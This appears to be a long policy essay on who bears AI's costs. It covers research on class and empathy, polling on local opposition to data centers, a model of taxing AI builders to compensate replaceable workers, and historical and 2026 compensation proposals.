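Some well-known studies suggest that money itself makes people less caring. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. They also reported that people led to think of themselves as high-ranking took more candy from a jar meant for children. Jennifer Stellar and colleagues found that students from poorer backgrounds felt more compassion while watching a film about children with cancer.

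Later studies mostly do not support the claim that poorer people are more generous. Angelos Stamos and colleagues (2020) repeated one of Piff's generosity experiments twice, publishing their plans in advance, and did not find that poorer people gave more. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) analyzed large national surveys and found in most comparisons that people of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) deliberately misdelivered letters to homes in a Dutch city and found that richer households were much more likely to send them on.

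The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Junhui Wu and colleagues, which combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants. People of higher social class helped or shared slightly more (a correlation of 0.065), but class accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in this behavior.

A generous executive can still have no idea what a month without pay is like. But there is little evidence that being rich makes AI optimists ignore others. If comfortable people misjudge what a layoff is like, it is more likely because they are not facing one.

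### Whether imagining someone else's position helps

There is little direct evidence on how to close an empathy gap about AI. In the closest experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that transformative AI might arrive at various dates from 2026 to 2060. They did not ask participants to imagine another person's situation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the early dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a basic income. Forecasts alone don't seem to produce much concern for people who lose work.

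Research on empathy in other areas has had mixed results. Claire Adida, Adeline Lo and Melina Platas (2018) asked Americans to imagine that they were refugees and say what they would take with them. This made people more willing to write to the president in support of refugees, but the effect was short-lived.

Imagining another person's situation can also make people more confident about what that person thinks or feels without making them more accurate. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley ran 25 experiments in which people tried to work out what another person thought or felt. Their guesses improved when they asked the person, but not when they imagined being in that person's place. An AI optimist who imagines being a laid-off clerk may picture how she would cope with her own savings and contacts.

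### Misjudgment on both sides

One thing that a comfortable observer can get wrong is what a job means to the person who does it. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. He sorted workers by what mainly attached them to their job:

| Main attachment | Share of workers | What most would do with a guaranteed income and no job |
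|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution | One third | Volunteer or care for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Company and belonging | 23% | Volunteer or care for others (51%) |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | Start a business or seek other work (55%) |

Most workers told Jacobs that they would leave their job if someone guaranteed them their current salary, though a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it. These shares were much the same for rich and poor, and for office and manual workers. A consultant who works for the money may assume that a dismissed receptionist has lost only her wage, when she has also lost the company of people she saw every day. A novelist who loves her work can make the opposite mistake and assume that a receptionist will miss a job she did only for the money.

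Critics of AI can also misjudge the people they want to protect. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports that workers with less formal education were often more optimistic about automation's effect on their job security, and that Black and Hispanic workers in the United States were far more optimistic than others about its effect on their jobs. These workers may be wrong, and they answered before AI agents could do long tasks. Even so, critics should ask some low-paid workers for their views before saying that AI frightens them.

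Disability makes the problem easier to see. The software Murinko depends on looks like a shortcut to someone who turns pages without thinking about it. But one user's account can't represent everyone's, as the dispute over National Novel Writing Month showed.

### How much of the dispute is about forecasts

If optimists and pessimists expect different things to happen, much of what looks like callousness could be honest disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on interviews with scientists, executives and writers from the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the stated and unstated premises behind them. They labeled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes or a value. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for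 where the reasoning diverged.

On jobs, 66 conclusions were optimistic and 36 were pessimistic. Of the 2,358 pairs compared, only 37% really contradicted each other. In the rest, both guests could be right, as when one says that AI will make society richer and the other says that it will hurt some workers badly.

Where guests did contradict each other, 47.8% of the root disagreements were about forecasts, 37.8% about causes, 7.5% about current facts and 6.7% about values. Optimists mostly argued that new jobs have always replaced old ones. Pessimists answered that this pattern may not hold now that AI can do the thinking as well, or that the gains will go to a few.

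Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed in separate interviews that AI or automation would eliminate jobs. They disagreed on whether the gains would spread and whether displaced workers would recover without help, which evidence could eventually settle. They also disagreed on whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it hurts, which is a question of values that evidence can't settle.

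The result is modest evidence against the view that AI optimists simply don't care. Podcast guests are mostly successful people, and values might diverge more in a sample that included clerks who had been dismissed. Koçak and colleagues also studied the reasons people gave, which may differ from their actual reasons. Someone who feels safe may find it easier to believe that displaced workers will soon find other jobs, and her empathy gap would then appear in the data as a forecast about employment. One rough test is whether people revise such forecasts when the evidence changes, as they should if their disagreement is honest.

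### The fight over data centers

People who live near data centers can see and hear one of AI's burdens. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults opposed a data center in their area in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant.

Opposition to local data centers has grown quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that it rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. Pollsters ask about different distances and offer different answer choices, so changes within each poll are more informative than differences between polls. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* still found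 majority opposition after the midterm elections.

Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. The project total includes postponed data centers, which may still open.

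Lichtenberg interprets the backlash against data centers as being about class. He cites a July poll in which only 16% of Americans thought data centers benefited both their area and the country, and about 60% thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. But Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition by income, education or race, so rich people seem to dislike having data centers nearby about as much as anyone else. Opposition differs more by party. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles, compared with 33% of Donald Trump's voters.

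Even people who want AI to advance often don't want a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. At least a quarter of these supporters therefore want AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby. They share the objections of people who live near data centers, so they don't need more empathy to understand them.

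### How supporters and opponents describe each other

Supporters of data centers often describe opponents as ignorant or foolish. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, asks whether people understand data centers and answers "Maybe not." According to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), Trump accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty. By October he was urging developers to pay communities a "dividend", and wrote that unpopular projects become popular once there is a deal.

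Opponents tend to talk about corporate power and who pays. Fortune quoted a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying that the cost of new electrical infrastructure "doesn’t go to the developer" but to the utility's customers. In a poll of registered voters by ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants more AI regulation, 80% agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities.

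The charge of ignorance is partly true. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people say they know a lot about data centers. E&E News reports that views in a Politico poll from early 2026 shifted noticeably when the question linked data centers to Trump, which suggests that those views weren't based on settled knowledge of the buildings. Many opponents probably overestimate the effect on their electricity bills and on the national water supply. But supporters can be ignorant too. More than half of them told Gallup that they expected job opportunities, though most data centers create few permanent jobs.

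Supporters also seem to misread what opponents want. When ARI offered voters a choice, 57% preferred strict rules that still allow construction, and 23% preferred to halt it. The question described the rules in appealing terms, so the real gap may be smaller. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) similarly reports that support for statewide bans weakens when companies promise to cover electricity costs and limit local damage.

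Electricity costs may not be opponents' main complaint. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs from a list of three reasons. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, about a fifth mentioned economic costs, including utility bills, and a similar share mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or a better use for the land. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, also concludes that many people care more about community life than about power bills. A developer who offers these people cheaper electricity has misunderstood their objection.

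Money would win over some people but not others. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% wanted at least $1 million. Some of the 22% may have been bargaining. Others probably meant that their home was not for sale, and they may find the offer of a dividend insulting.

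These polls don't measure how well either side understands the other. A better test would be to ask supporters and opponents to guess each other's reasons, then compare the guesses with the real answers. More in Common, which ran Jacobs's survey, did something similar with American Democrats and Republicans in 2019. Each group thought that almost twice as many people on the other side held extreme views as really did.

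### Whether calling people privileged helps

Collinsworth calls AI optimists privileged, and Arora says the same of pessimists. Both may be describing real advantages, but people often react badly to being told they are privileged. L. Taylor Phillips and Brian Lowery (2020) found that people who read about the advantages of their own social class responded by claiming more hardship in their lives. Christopher Quarles and Lia Bozarth (2022) asked 924 Americans about renaming college buildings. When the question used the term "white privilege" rather than "racial inequality", fewer white people supported the change and the discussion got worse.

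Calling a group privileged can also fail to increase sympathy for people outside it, even among those who accept the label. Erin Cooley and colleagues (2019) had Americans read about white privilege and then about a poor man. Among social liberals, reading about privilege reduced sympathy for the man when he was white and did not increase it when he was Black. If calling AI users privileged has the same effect, readers who accept that description might feel less sympathy for a poor disabled user and no more for a laid-off clerk.

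Most of this research concerns race, where the word has a long and bitter history, so people may react less strongly to it in an argument about software. The word can also help people it isn't aimed at, such as a family near a power plant who want to explain why the plant seems harmless to people far away. But using it to persuade an AI optimist probably widens the empathy gap.

A more specific statement has a better chance, because an optimist who hears that she lives 500 km from the turbines can check it, and it isn't about her character. Hearing from the people affected may work better still. In field experiments on immigration and transgender rights, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that conversations in which people heard about someone else's experience lastingly reduced prejudice. Logsdon's account of life beside the turbines and Murinko's account of law school both describe such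 experiences, and the listener doesn't have to admit to anything first.

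## Whether those who lose can be compensated

Collinsworth and Arora disagree about whom AI helps, but neither says much about compensating the people it hurts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a version of a third view, that AI makes some workers poorer but its gains are large enough to compensate them. Fortune (2026) reports that he has suggested a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor.

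Economic theory can help show whether the gains from AI would be large enough to compensate those who lose, but earlier upheavals are a better guide to whether the winners would actually pay.

### Three kinds of worker

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out which taxes would leave every group of workers better off. They sort workers by their relationship to AI instead of by skill. *Replaceable workers* do tasks that AI can also do, such as translation, customer service and routine coding. *AI builders*, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to make AI but could also work elsewhere. Everyone else, including nurses, teachers and many managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, though they may use it.

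The model has two sectors, one making AI and one making all other goods and services. Each has a *production function*, a formula for how much it can produce with a given set of workers:

AI = A × S₁^a × C₁^(1−a)

Goods = B × (S₂ + AI)^s × C₂^c × F^f

S₁ and C₁ are the replaceable workers and the AI builders who make AI. S₂ and C₂ are those who work in the rest of the economy, alongside the other workers, F. A and B measure how productive the two sectors are. The exponents measure how much output depends on each input, and s, c and f add up to 1. If s is 0.3, a 1% increase in S₂ + AI raises output by about 0.3%.

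The plus sign in the second formula means that one unit of AI does the same job as one replaceable worker. No firm will therefore pay such a worker more than the unit costs, which puts these workers at risk.

While A is low, AI costs more than the workers it could replace, and nobody makes any. Above a first threshold, firms use both, and some workers move into making AI. Above a second, AI does all the replaceable work outside the AI sector. The thresholds are

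first = (1 ÷ Φ) × [(S ÷ C) × c ÷ s]^(1−a)

second = (1 ÷ Φ) × [(S ÷ C) × (s × (1−a) + c) ÷ (s × a)]^(1−a)

where S and C are the total numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders, and Φ is a^a × (1−a)^(1−a).

Between the thresholds, AI gets cheaper as it improves, and replaceable workers' pay falls with its price. AI builders' pay rises because the AI sector competes with other employers for them. Total output rises too, since the same workforce gets more done. The other workers' pay rises in step with output.

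### An illustrative economy

This example uses invented numbers to show how the equations work. Ten million people each earn $50,000, so total output is $500 billion. Three million are replaceable, two million are AI builders and five million are other workers. If a is ½, s is 0.3, c is 0.2 and f is 0.5, then Φ is ½, the first threshold is 2 and the second is about 3.74.

At a productivity of 2, making AI just breaks even, because one replaceable worker and one AI builder cost two salaries and together produce AI that does the work of two replaceable workers.

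Between the thresholds, AI builders earn (A × Φ)^(1 ÷ (1−a)) times as much as replaceable workers. If productivity rises to 3, this is 1.5², or 2.25 times as much. The two groups together always receive half of output, because s and c add up to 0.5. There are three replaceable workers for every two AI builders, so replaceable workers and AI builders divide that half in the ratio 3 to 4.5. Replaceable workers' share of output therefore falls from 30% to 20%, and AI builders' share rises from 20% to 30%.

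Half of the replaceable workers and a third of the AI builders now make AI, and their AI does the work of 3 million replaceable workers. The rest of the economy now has the work of 4.5 million replaceable workers instead of 3 million, but a third fewer AI builders. Its output is 1.5^0.3 × (2/3)^0.2, or about 1.041, times what it was.

| Group | Number | Pay at productivity 2 | Pay at productivity 3 | Pay at 3 after tax and transfer |
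|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | 3 million | $50,000 | $34,700 | $50,000 |
| AI builders | 2 million | $50,000 | $78,100 | $55,200 |
| Other workers | 5 million | $50,000 | $52,100 | $52,100 |

Output rises by 4%, while replaceable workers lose 31% of their pay and AI builders gain 56%. The replaceable workers lose $45.9 billion in total, more than twice the $20.7 billion increase in output, but the other two groups gain $66.6 billion between them, which is enough to compensate them. A tax of about 29% on AI builders' pay would bring every replaceable worker back to $50,000 and leave the AI builders 10% better off than before. The change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even without the tax, but it is a Pareto improvement only with the tax.

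Retraining would not close the pay gap in this model. If some replaceable workers became AI builders, more people would earn the higher salary, but the ratio between the two salaries would stay at 2.25. Between the thresholds, that ratio depends only on how productive AI is and on the mix of workers needed to make it.

### How the tax changes as AI improves

Jackson and Kanik find that the tax needed to restore replaceable workers' old pay is hump-shaped. It rises at first, as their pay falls, and declines later, when AI builders earn so much that a smaller share of their pay is enough. A more generous goal is to let everyone's pay grow at the same rate as output, and the tax for that doesn't come back down. In the illustrative economy, the two taxes are:

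| AI productivity | 2 | 3 | 3.74 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that restores replaceable workers' old pay | 0% | 29% | 35% | 25% |
| Tax that makes everyone's pay grow equally | 0% | 33% | 43% | 43% |

Here the lower tax peaks at the second threshold. Beyond it, replaceable workers' pay starts to grow again along with output, but without help it would not return to $50,000 until output had doubled, at a productivity of about 27.

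The outlook is worse if AI can help make AI. In that version of the model, the second threshold disappears and the pay gap widens without limit. At a productivity of 6, replaceable workers in the example would earn about $15,700 before transfers, compared with $31,700 in the basic version. The tax needed to compensate them would be about 36% instead of 25%.

### If one company sells all the AI

Jackson and Kanik find that when a single company sells AI, taxing its profit would not at first raise enough to compensate the workers who lose. The monopolist starts out selling very little AI at a very small margin, so its profit is tiny, while the pay of every replaceable worker is already falling. In their simulation, profit covers the workers' losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government would have to tax AI builders too.

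A monopolist also charges more for AI and sells less of it. This softens the fall in replaceable workers' pay but lowers total output, so there is less to share. With compensation in place, workers do better if the government caps the price of AI at its competitive level or taxes away the entire profit. A partial profit tax helps less, because the company still has reason to restrict sales.

The real market is somewhere between these cases, since several companies compete to sell AI and some models are free to download. Still, the result suggests that relying on AI companies' profits alone to pay for compensation is risky, because the losses may come years before the profits.

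### What the model leaves out

In the model, people work the same amount whatever the tax, so taxing them costs the economy nothing. Real engineers might work less, move abroad or take their pay in a form that is harder to tax. In the example, AI builders have only $10.3 billion left over after repaying the losers. If they alone paid, and raising and delivering each dollar wasted more than about 23 cents, they would be worse off than before AI improved. Federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis from 1992 puts the economic cost of taxation at 25 cents per dollar. On that estimate, the repayment would narrowly fail unless other workers also gave up part of their gains.

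The government would also have to know who is replaceable. Tax records wouldn't distinguish a young applicant who can't get hired because of AI from anyone else with a low income. The model also has no unemployment, so everyone whom AI displaces moves straight into other work, and half of the replaceable workers in the example end up in the AI industry. Jackson and Kanik point out that the effect on pay doesn't require the AI sector to employ many people. But a receptionist in a small town who can't find any job loses much more than 31% of her pay.

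The model doesn't include pollution. Compensating displaced translators would do nothing for the families beside the turbines in Southaven, and it is hard to say how much money would make up for a child's asthma. Preventing the harm with better emission controls avoids having to decide on an amount.

The largest omission is probably the owners of capital. In the competitive version, all output is paid out as wages. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that part of the gain could go to owners of scarce inputs such as computers, energy and land, and say that the tax should then fall on those owners too.

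*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains why owners of wealth could receive a large part of the gains from automation. It assumes that savers will hold more wealth only if they earn a higher return. When firms automate, they need more machines and software, which raises the return on wealth. People who already own a lot then get richer faster, while wages at the bottom can stagnate. In many other economic models, savers supply as much capital as firms want without asking for a higher return, so workers eventually receive the gains.

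A tax on engineers' salaries would miss the gains that go to owners of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that if AI eventually does all work, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital may be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. He adds that many of the best returns on AI have gone to investors in private companies, whose shares ordinary retirement accounts can't easily buy. Even if he is right, a worldwide tax seems a long way off, because it would need agreement among governments that now compete for the same companies.

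### British workers during industrialization

British industrialization created enough wealth to compensate the people it harmed, but most never received compensation. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Much of the difference went to profits. Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages rose by 123%.

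The size of the gap depends on which prices and wages historians use, and Gregory Clark's figures show workers doing better in the early nineteenth century than Allen's do. But even on Clark's figures, handloom weavers did far worse than the average worker.

The weavers asked for help and got very little. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to give them a minimum wage. In 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher, aiming to make people who could work enter a workhouse to receive it. Few weavers could vote, so politicians had little to fear from refusing them. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 54 when wages began to catch up in 1840.

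### American aid after Chinese imports

In 1962, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to compensate American workers who lost their jobs to imports, by paying for retraining and extended income support. The program's hardest test came after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011.

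Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated in 2019 that trade with China, by lowering prices, gained American consumers about $400,000 for every job lost. If that is even roughly right, consumers could have paid each displaced worker several years' wages and still kept much of the gain.

In 2013 Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured how much government help people received by comparing areas more and less exposed to Chinese goods. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, households' annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. That is roughly $90 per working-age adult, or about a sixth of the lost wages. Most of this money came from programs unrelated to trade, such as medical benefits, retirement pensions and disability payments. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program meant for workers hurt by imports,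 provided 23 cents of the $58.

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program helped the workers it reached. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators, and found that those who were approved earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. The program's main failure was that it reached so few people. Workers had to apply as a group and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. Its authority to accept new groups lapsed in July 2022.

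A similar program for AI would be even harder to run. A factory worker can often identify the foreign goods that replaced the ones she made, but a clerk whose firm adopted AI, lost a customer and reorganized in the same year can't easily prove which of these led to her losing her job.

### What is in force in late 2026

A few existing measures protect or pay people whom AI might harm, though none of them repays most of a large loss.

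| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| State unemployment insurance | In force | Employees who lose their jobs, for a limited time |
| AEP Ohio's data center tariff | In force since July 2025 | The utility's other customers |
| Dominion's new rate class in Virginia | Approved, to start in January 2027 | The utility's other customers |
| New York's pause on state permits | In force since July 2026 | People who would live near new large data centers |
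| New York legislature's stricter bill | Passed, not yet signed | The same people, and those near somewhat smaller sites |
| Federal investment accounts for newborns | In force | Children born from 2025 through 2028 |

Unemployment insurance is the most important of these for workers, and it varies widely by state. A clerk dismissed by the invented firm, who earned $50,000 a year, would lose $25,000 in six months out of work. A state that replaced half her pay for 26 weeks would give her $12,500. Florida has long paid at most $275 a week, for as few as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so she could get as little as $3,300 there. Graduates who have never had a job and most freelancers normally get nothing in any state.

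The new electricity tariffs deal with a different loss, the cost to households of capacity that data centers reserve but don't use. In Ohio, regulators require new data centers that use more than 25 megawatts to pay AEP Ohio for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85, so households don't have to cover the other 45. After the utility announced the terms, developers' requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests many of the earlier requests were speculative. Virginia's rules will be similar, with 14-year contracts.

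These tariffs seem to be the clearest case of making people who profit from AI cover a cost that would otherwise fall on others. Their advantage is that a utility knows exactly who its customers are and what it built for each data center. But they don't protect anyone from higher wholesale prices.

### New York's pause

New York went further in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul became the first governor to pause large data centers statewide. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), her order stops the state's environmental agency from deciding on certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more if their applications were still incomplete. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Local governments can still issue their own permits.

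Officials expect New York's pause on permitting large data centers to last about a year. However, the order sets no deadline and runs until the state finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, recalls that New York Governor Hochul ruled out a data center moratorium in May because she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. By October the pause was central to her reelection campaign. She said the 30 applications then pending had helped persuade her. Requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025 alone.

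The pause does not compensate anyone. It delays new harm while officials decide who should pay for it, but it does not help people who already live near a data center. Compensation might come later through a fund that the order directs regulators to consider. Data centers would have to pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool, which would cover the cost if one of them closed early. The order also directs the state's development agency to write a guide that towns can use to bargain for local hiring, infrastructure and community funds. Towns with good lawyers may benefit much more from such a guide than poor rural towns.

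The legislature has passed a bill that would do more than the governor's order. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the bill would pause permits for sites above 20 megawatts for a year and create separate electricity and water rates for data centers. It would also require large data centers to fund programs in the communities that host them, whereas the governor's order only helps towns negotiate. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported on December 2 that the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul.

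Lawmakers in several other states have proposed pauses too. The Rockefeller Institute lists thresholds from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin. Until more of these proposals pass, a developer can avoid New York's pause by building in a neighboring state, where other people will live with the noise and exhaust.

### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June whose proposals depend on the unemployment rate. With unemployment around 5%, Anthropic recommends measures it thinks make sense in almost any future. These include tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them, training tied to particular employers, and *wage insurance*, which pays displaced workers part of the difference if their next job pays less.

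Wage insurance already exists on a small scale. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, some workers aged 50 and over could get half of the difference between their old and new pay for two years, up to $10,000. Anthropic cites American evidence that it helped people return to work and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but also notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. On those terms, a clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $45,000 would receive $5,000 in total, but would lose $50,000 in wages over the next decade if her pay never recovered.

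Anthropic also wants to expand the federal accounts for newborns, into which the government puts $1,000 per child. It would open them to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and let AI companies' shares fund part of them. Anthropic admits that the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years.

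Anthropic proposes extending unemployment benefits automatically if unemployment reaches 10%, and adding monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out. The payments would also go to new workers who have searched for some time without finding a job, so this is one of the few proposals that would reach the young people whom employers seem to be turning away. At that level of unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, as long as they applied to every firm.

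The framework includes new taxes, such as a higher capital gains tax or a levy on AI use, and a basic income only for the case where unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate any of these but is willing to pay its fair share.

If governments wait for unemployment to rise, they could act too late. In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers lose almost a third of their pay without anyone becoming unemployed, and the tax is needed as soon as pay starts to fall. Payroll data also show fewer openings for beginners without a large fall in total employment. Anthropic recognizes the problem and says governments should also watch wages, participation and labor's share of income, but it doesn't say how far any of these would have to fall to trigger the next set of measures. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in leaving new taxes for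 last, although nobody yet knows how severe the losses will be.

### What OpenAI and legislators propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". They include higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, on corporate income and possibly on automated labor. The most ambitious, as Fortune describes it, is a national wealth fund that AI companies would help start and that would pay citizens directly.

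Such a fund would reach everyone, including people who could never prove that AI had harmed them. Alaska has run one on oil money for decades and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. But the payments would be small, because even $1,000 a year for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $270 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need almost $7 trillion to cover that. The payment would replace about 7% of the $15,300 a year lost by the replaceable workers in the example, and people who gained from AI would receive the same amount.

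Some politicians have similar ideas, all of which remain proposals. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, for retraining and infrastructure, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large corporations that replace workers. Brookings reports that officials and candidates have also backed more generous unemployment insurance and broad public ownership of shares, and that other proposals would tax the *tokens*, or small pieces of text, that companies process with AI.

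A tax on AI use might raise very little. The invented firm with 100 clerks pays $100,000 a year for its AI tool, so a 10% tax on that would raise $10,000. The ten clerks it dismissed lost $250,000 between them, and repaying them in a year would take a tax of 250%. The owners could afford even that, since they saved $400,000, but most of their gain comes from the wages they no longer pay. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the gap between what firms spend on it and what they gain from it will grow. A tax on the firm's profits, or on its owners' capital gains, would come closer to taxing that gain.

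*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares responses under several combinations of faster growth, job loss and a larger share of income for capital. A larger share for capital could make compensation harder to fund. American governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, as Anthropic notes, so if AI moves income from workers to owners, revenue will grow more slowly than the economy while more people need support.

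No American tax would help workers in other countries. If a call center in Manila loses its contracts to AI sold from San Francisco, the profits are taxable mainly in the United States, while the people who lost their jobs depend on the Philippine government for help. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection. Some of the rest will gain from cheap AI tutors and medical advice, but nobody is obliged to compensate those who lose their work to AI.
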